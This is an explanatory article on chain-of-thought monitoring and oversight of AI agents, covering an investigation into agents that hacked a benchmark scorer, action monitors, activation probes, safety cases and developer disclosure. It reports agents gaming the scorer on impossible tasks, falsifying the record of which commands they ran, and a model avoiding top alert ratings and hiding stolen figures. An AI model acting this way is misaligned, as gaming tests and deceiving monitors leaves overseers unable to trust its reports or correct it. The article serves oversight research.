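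One person reading 70,000 messages at half a minute each would need nearly 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, before starting on the transcripts. The investigators had to use AI models to sort the material, and their classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automated scorer from attempts to tamper with the logs. A researcher quoted by Axios similarly concluded that people cannot realistically monitor so much agent activity without more AI. All of this text was available and most of it was readable, so better access would not have solved the problem.

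The written reasoning was particularly useful for establishing the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning and messages that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make cheating pass as legitimate work. Axios described the break-in as an attempt to get the answers to a benchmark test, which is a natural guess from the agents' actions, but hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

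The investigators could also use the agents' reasoning to check the record of their actions. To guard against the scorer reading their transcripts, the agents developed ways to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such a deception, although all the examples they saw were small in scale. The agents made little effort to falsify their chains of thought. Without the reasoning, the investigators would have had to rely on the part of the record that the agents were trying to falsify.

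If models stopped writing down their reasoning, investigators would still have messages between agents, which AISI treats as a separate source of evidence. They could also rerun the model on a saved transcript and examine its activations with tools that are too slow for live monitoring. But the rerun requires the exact version of the model and everything it had in memory. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions, and developers would then have to save those vectors and weights too.

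METR wants independent investigators to look further into causes. The Decoder reports that METR's proposed questions include how an agent's reasoning evolved, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Experiments on the model can partly answer whether it would have done something worse, but working out how its reasoning evolved depends much more on what the model wrote.

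### Other sources of evidence

Taylor and colleagues consider monitoring of actions a floor for oversight, because some harmful acts are incriminating whatever the model was thinking. Such monitoring works fairly well against obvious sabotage. When OpenAI ordered Astra to sabotage simulated company systems, a sensitive monitor with access to the full transcript missed almost nothing. The production system also has to rate how urgent each alert is, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest rating. A developer can make such a system more cautious, but staff will then have to handle more false alarms.

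Blocking or undoing suspicious actions can limit damage even when nobody knows the motive. This works less well against deliberately poor work, because nobody can judge the result quickly. Even a clear improvement in action monitoring can be misleading. Astra scored better than Sol on one test partly because it hid stolen figures in conspicuous places, while Sol hid them more subtly. A later model could learn to hide them less conspicuously than Astra did.

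Activations could reveal decisions that appear in neither text nor actions. According to Taylor and colleagues, developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced tools are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. A probe must also target something specific, and outsiders usually can't run one because they lack access to the model's internals. Developers could also train models to confess to misbehaviour. Many of the experts thought that honesty training could become central to oversight with enough work. However, a model might learn to be honest only in training situations, and its confessions would be least useful if it had learned to give false ones.

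Developers could also keep more reasoning in text. Training for monitorability has worked in small experiments. A smaller model that reasons for longer can also be easier to monitor than a larger model with the same accuracy, although it costs more to run. A company might reserve smaller models for work where a hidden decision would be especially harmful, such as checking other models.

Limits on architecture would prevent the most drastic loss, in which a model reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything. The limits would have to cover memory and communication between agents to protect investigations as well as live monitoring. If only one company accepts them, it may fall behind its rivals, and outsiders cannot verify that it keeps to them without seeing its designs. The limits would also do little about silent reasoning that comes from better training.

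### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Taylor and colleagues note that safety cases increasingly rely on evidence from oversight. For instance, a developer might argue that its model rarely attempts sabotage and that monitors catch most attempts. If a monitor supplies the evidence for both claims, a fall in detection weakens both.

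For every case that a monitor flags, it misses (1 − d)/d on average, where d is again its detection rate. That is about one missed case for every 19 flagged at a detection rate of 95%, and one for every case flagged at 50%. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 50% and the number of flags stays the same, the estimate of undetected sabotage rises 19-fold. A developer that updated the detection rate but kept its old estimate of how often the model attempts sabotage would raise the figure only tenfold.

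OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra partly follow this structure. The company said its alignment tests made it confident in the release despite the fall in monitorability. The tests that depend on visible actions support that argument much better than the flag count does. Some experts in AISI's study questioned how much tests that tempt a model to misbehave can show, because the model may recognise the test. If they are right, these tests can't fully replace the evidence that monitoring used to provide.

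OpenAI also attached a condition to its promise not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit. The promise applies only "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning ways to show that good behaviour carries over to situations outside training. This exception is reasonable if the new evidence is strong, but OpenAI has not said what evidence would be enough, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its promise.

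### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman want developers to report one main measure for each of the five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. In their November 2026 paper, they audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made public and gave all three the same marks.

| Condition | What the developer would disclose | Result for all three |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and hard reasoning needs it | Raw reasoning and architectural details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
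| People can read it | A legibility score | Partial |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Partial |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | How much it improves detection | Full |

Davies and Bearman argue that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported on each measure. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, since no company has fully disclosed any of the first four. Full disclosure may be harder than partial disclosure, particularly where it involves commercial secrets. Competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore allow access only to qualified outsiders, such as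 government bodies and evaluators who work inside the companies.

Access to raw chains of thought affects how well outside evaluators can monitor a model. AISI had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning to monitor it in hacking tests, but found that up to 80% of them were missing on long tasks. METR has already received raw chains of thought from several developers in a pilot project, so companies can share them under agreed terms.

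Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but not which tests they should use. This lets methods improve and makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. But two companies could then report detection rates that nobody can compare, a problem Davies and Bearman find in current disclosures. They recommend that people with deeper access repeat the audit. A shared set of private tests, run by an outside body on every company's models, would do more to make the rates comparable.

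Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that goes beyond disclosure. It would require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not declined. The burden of proof would fall on the company, but regulators would need a reliable test of monitorability before they could enforce the requirement.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Küsters points out that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The internal model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that requires reports only when a company launches a model would not have covered it.
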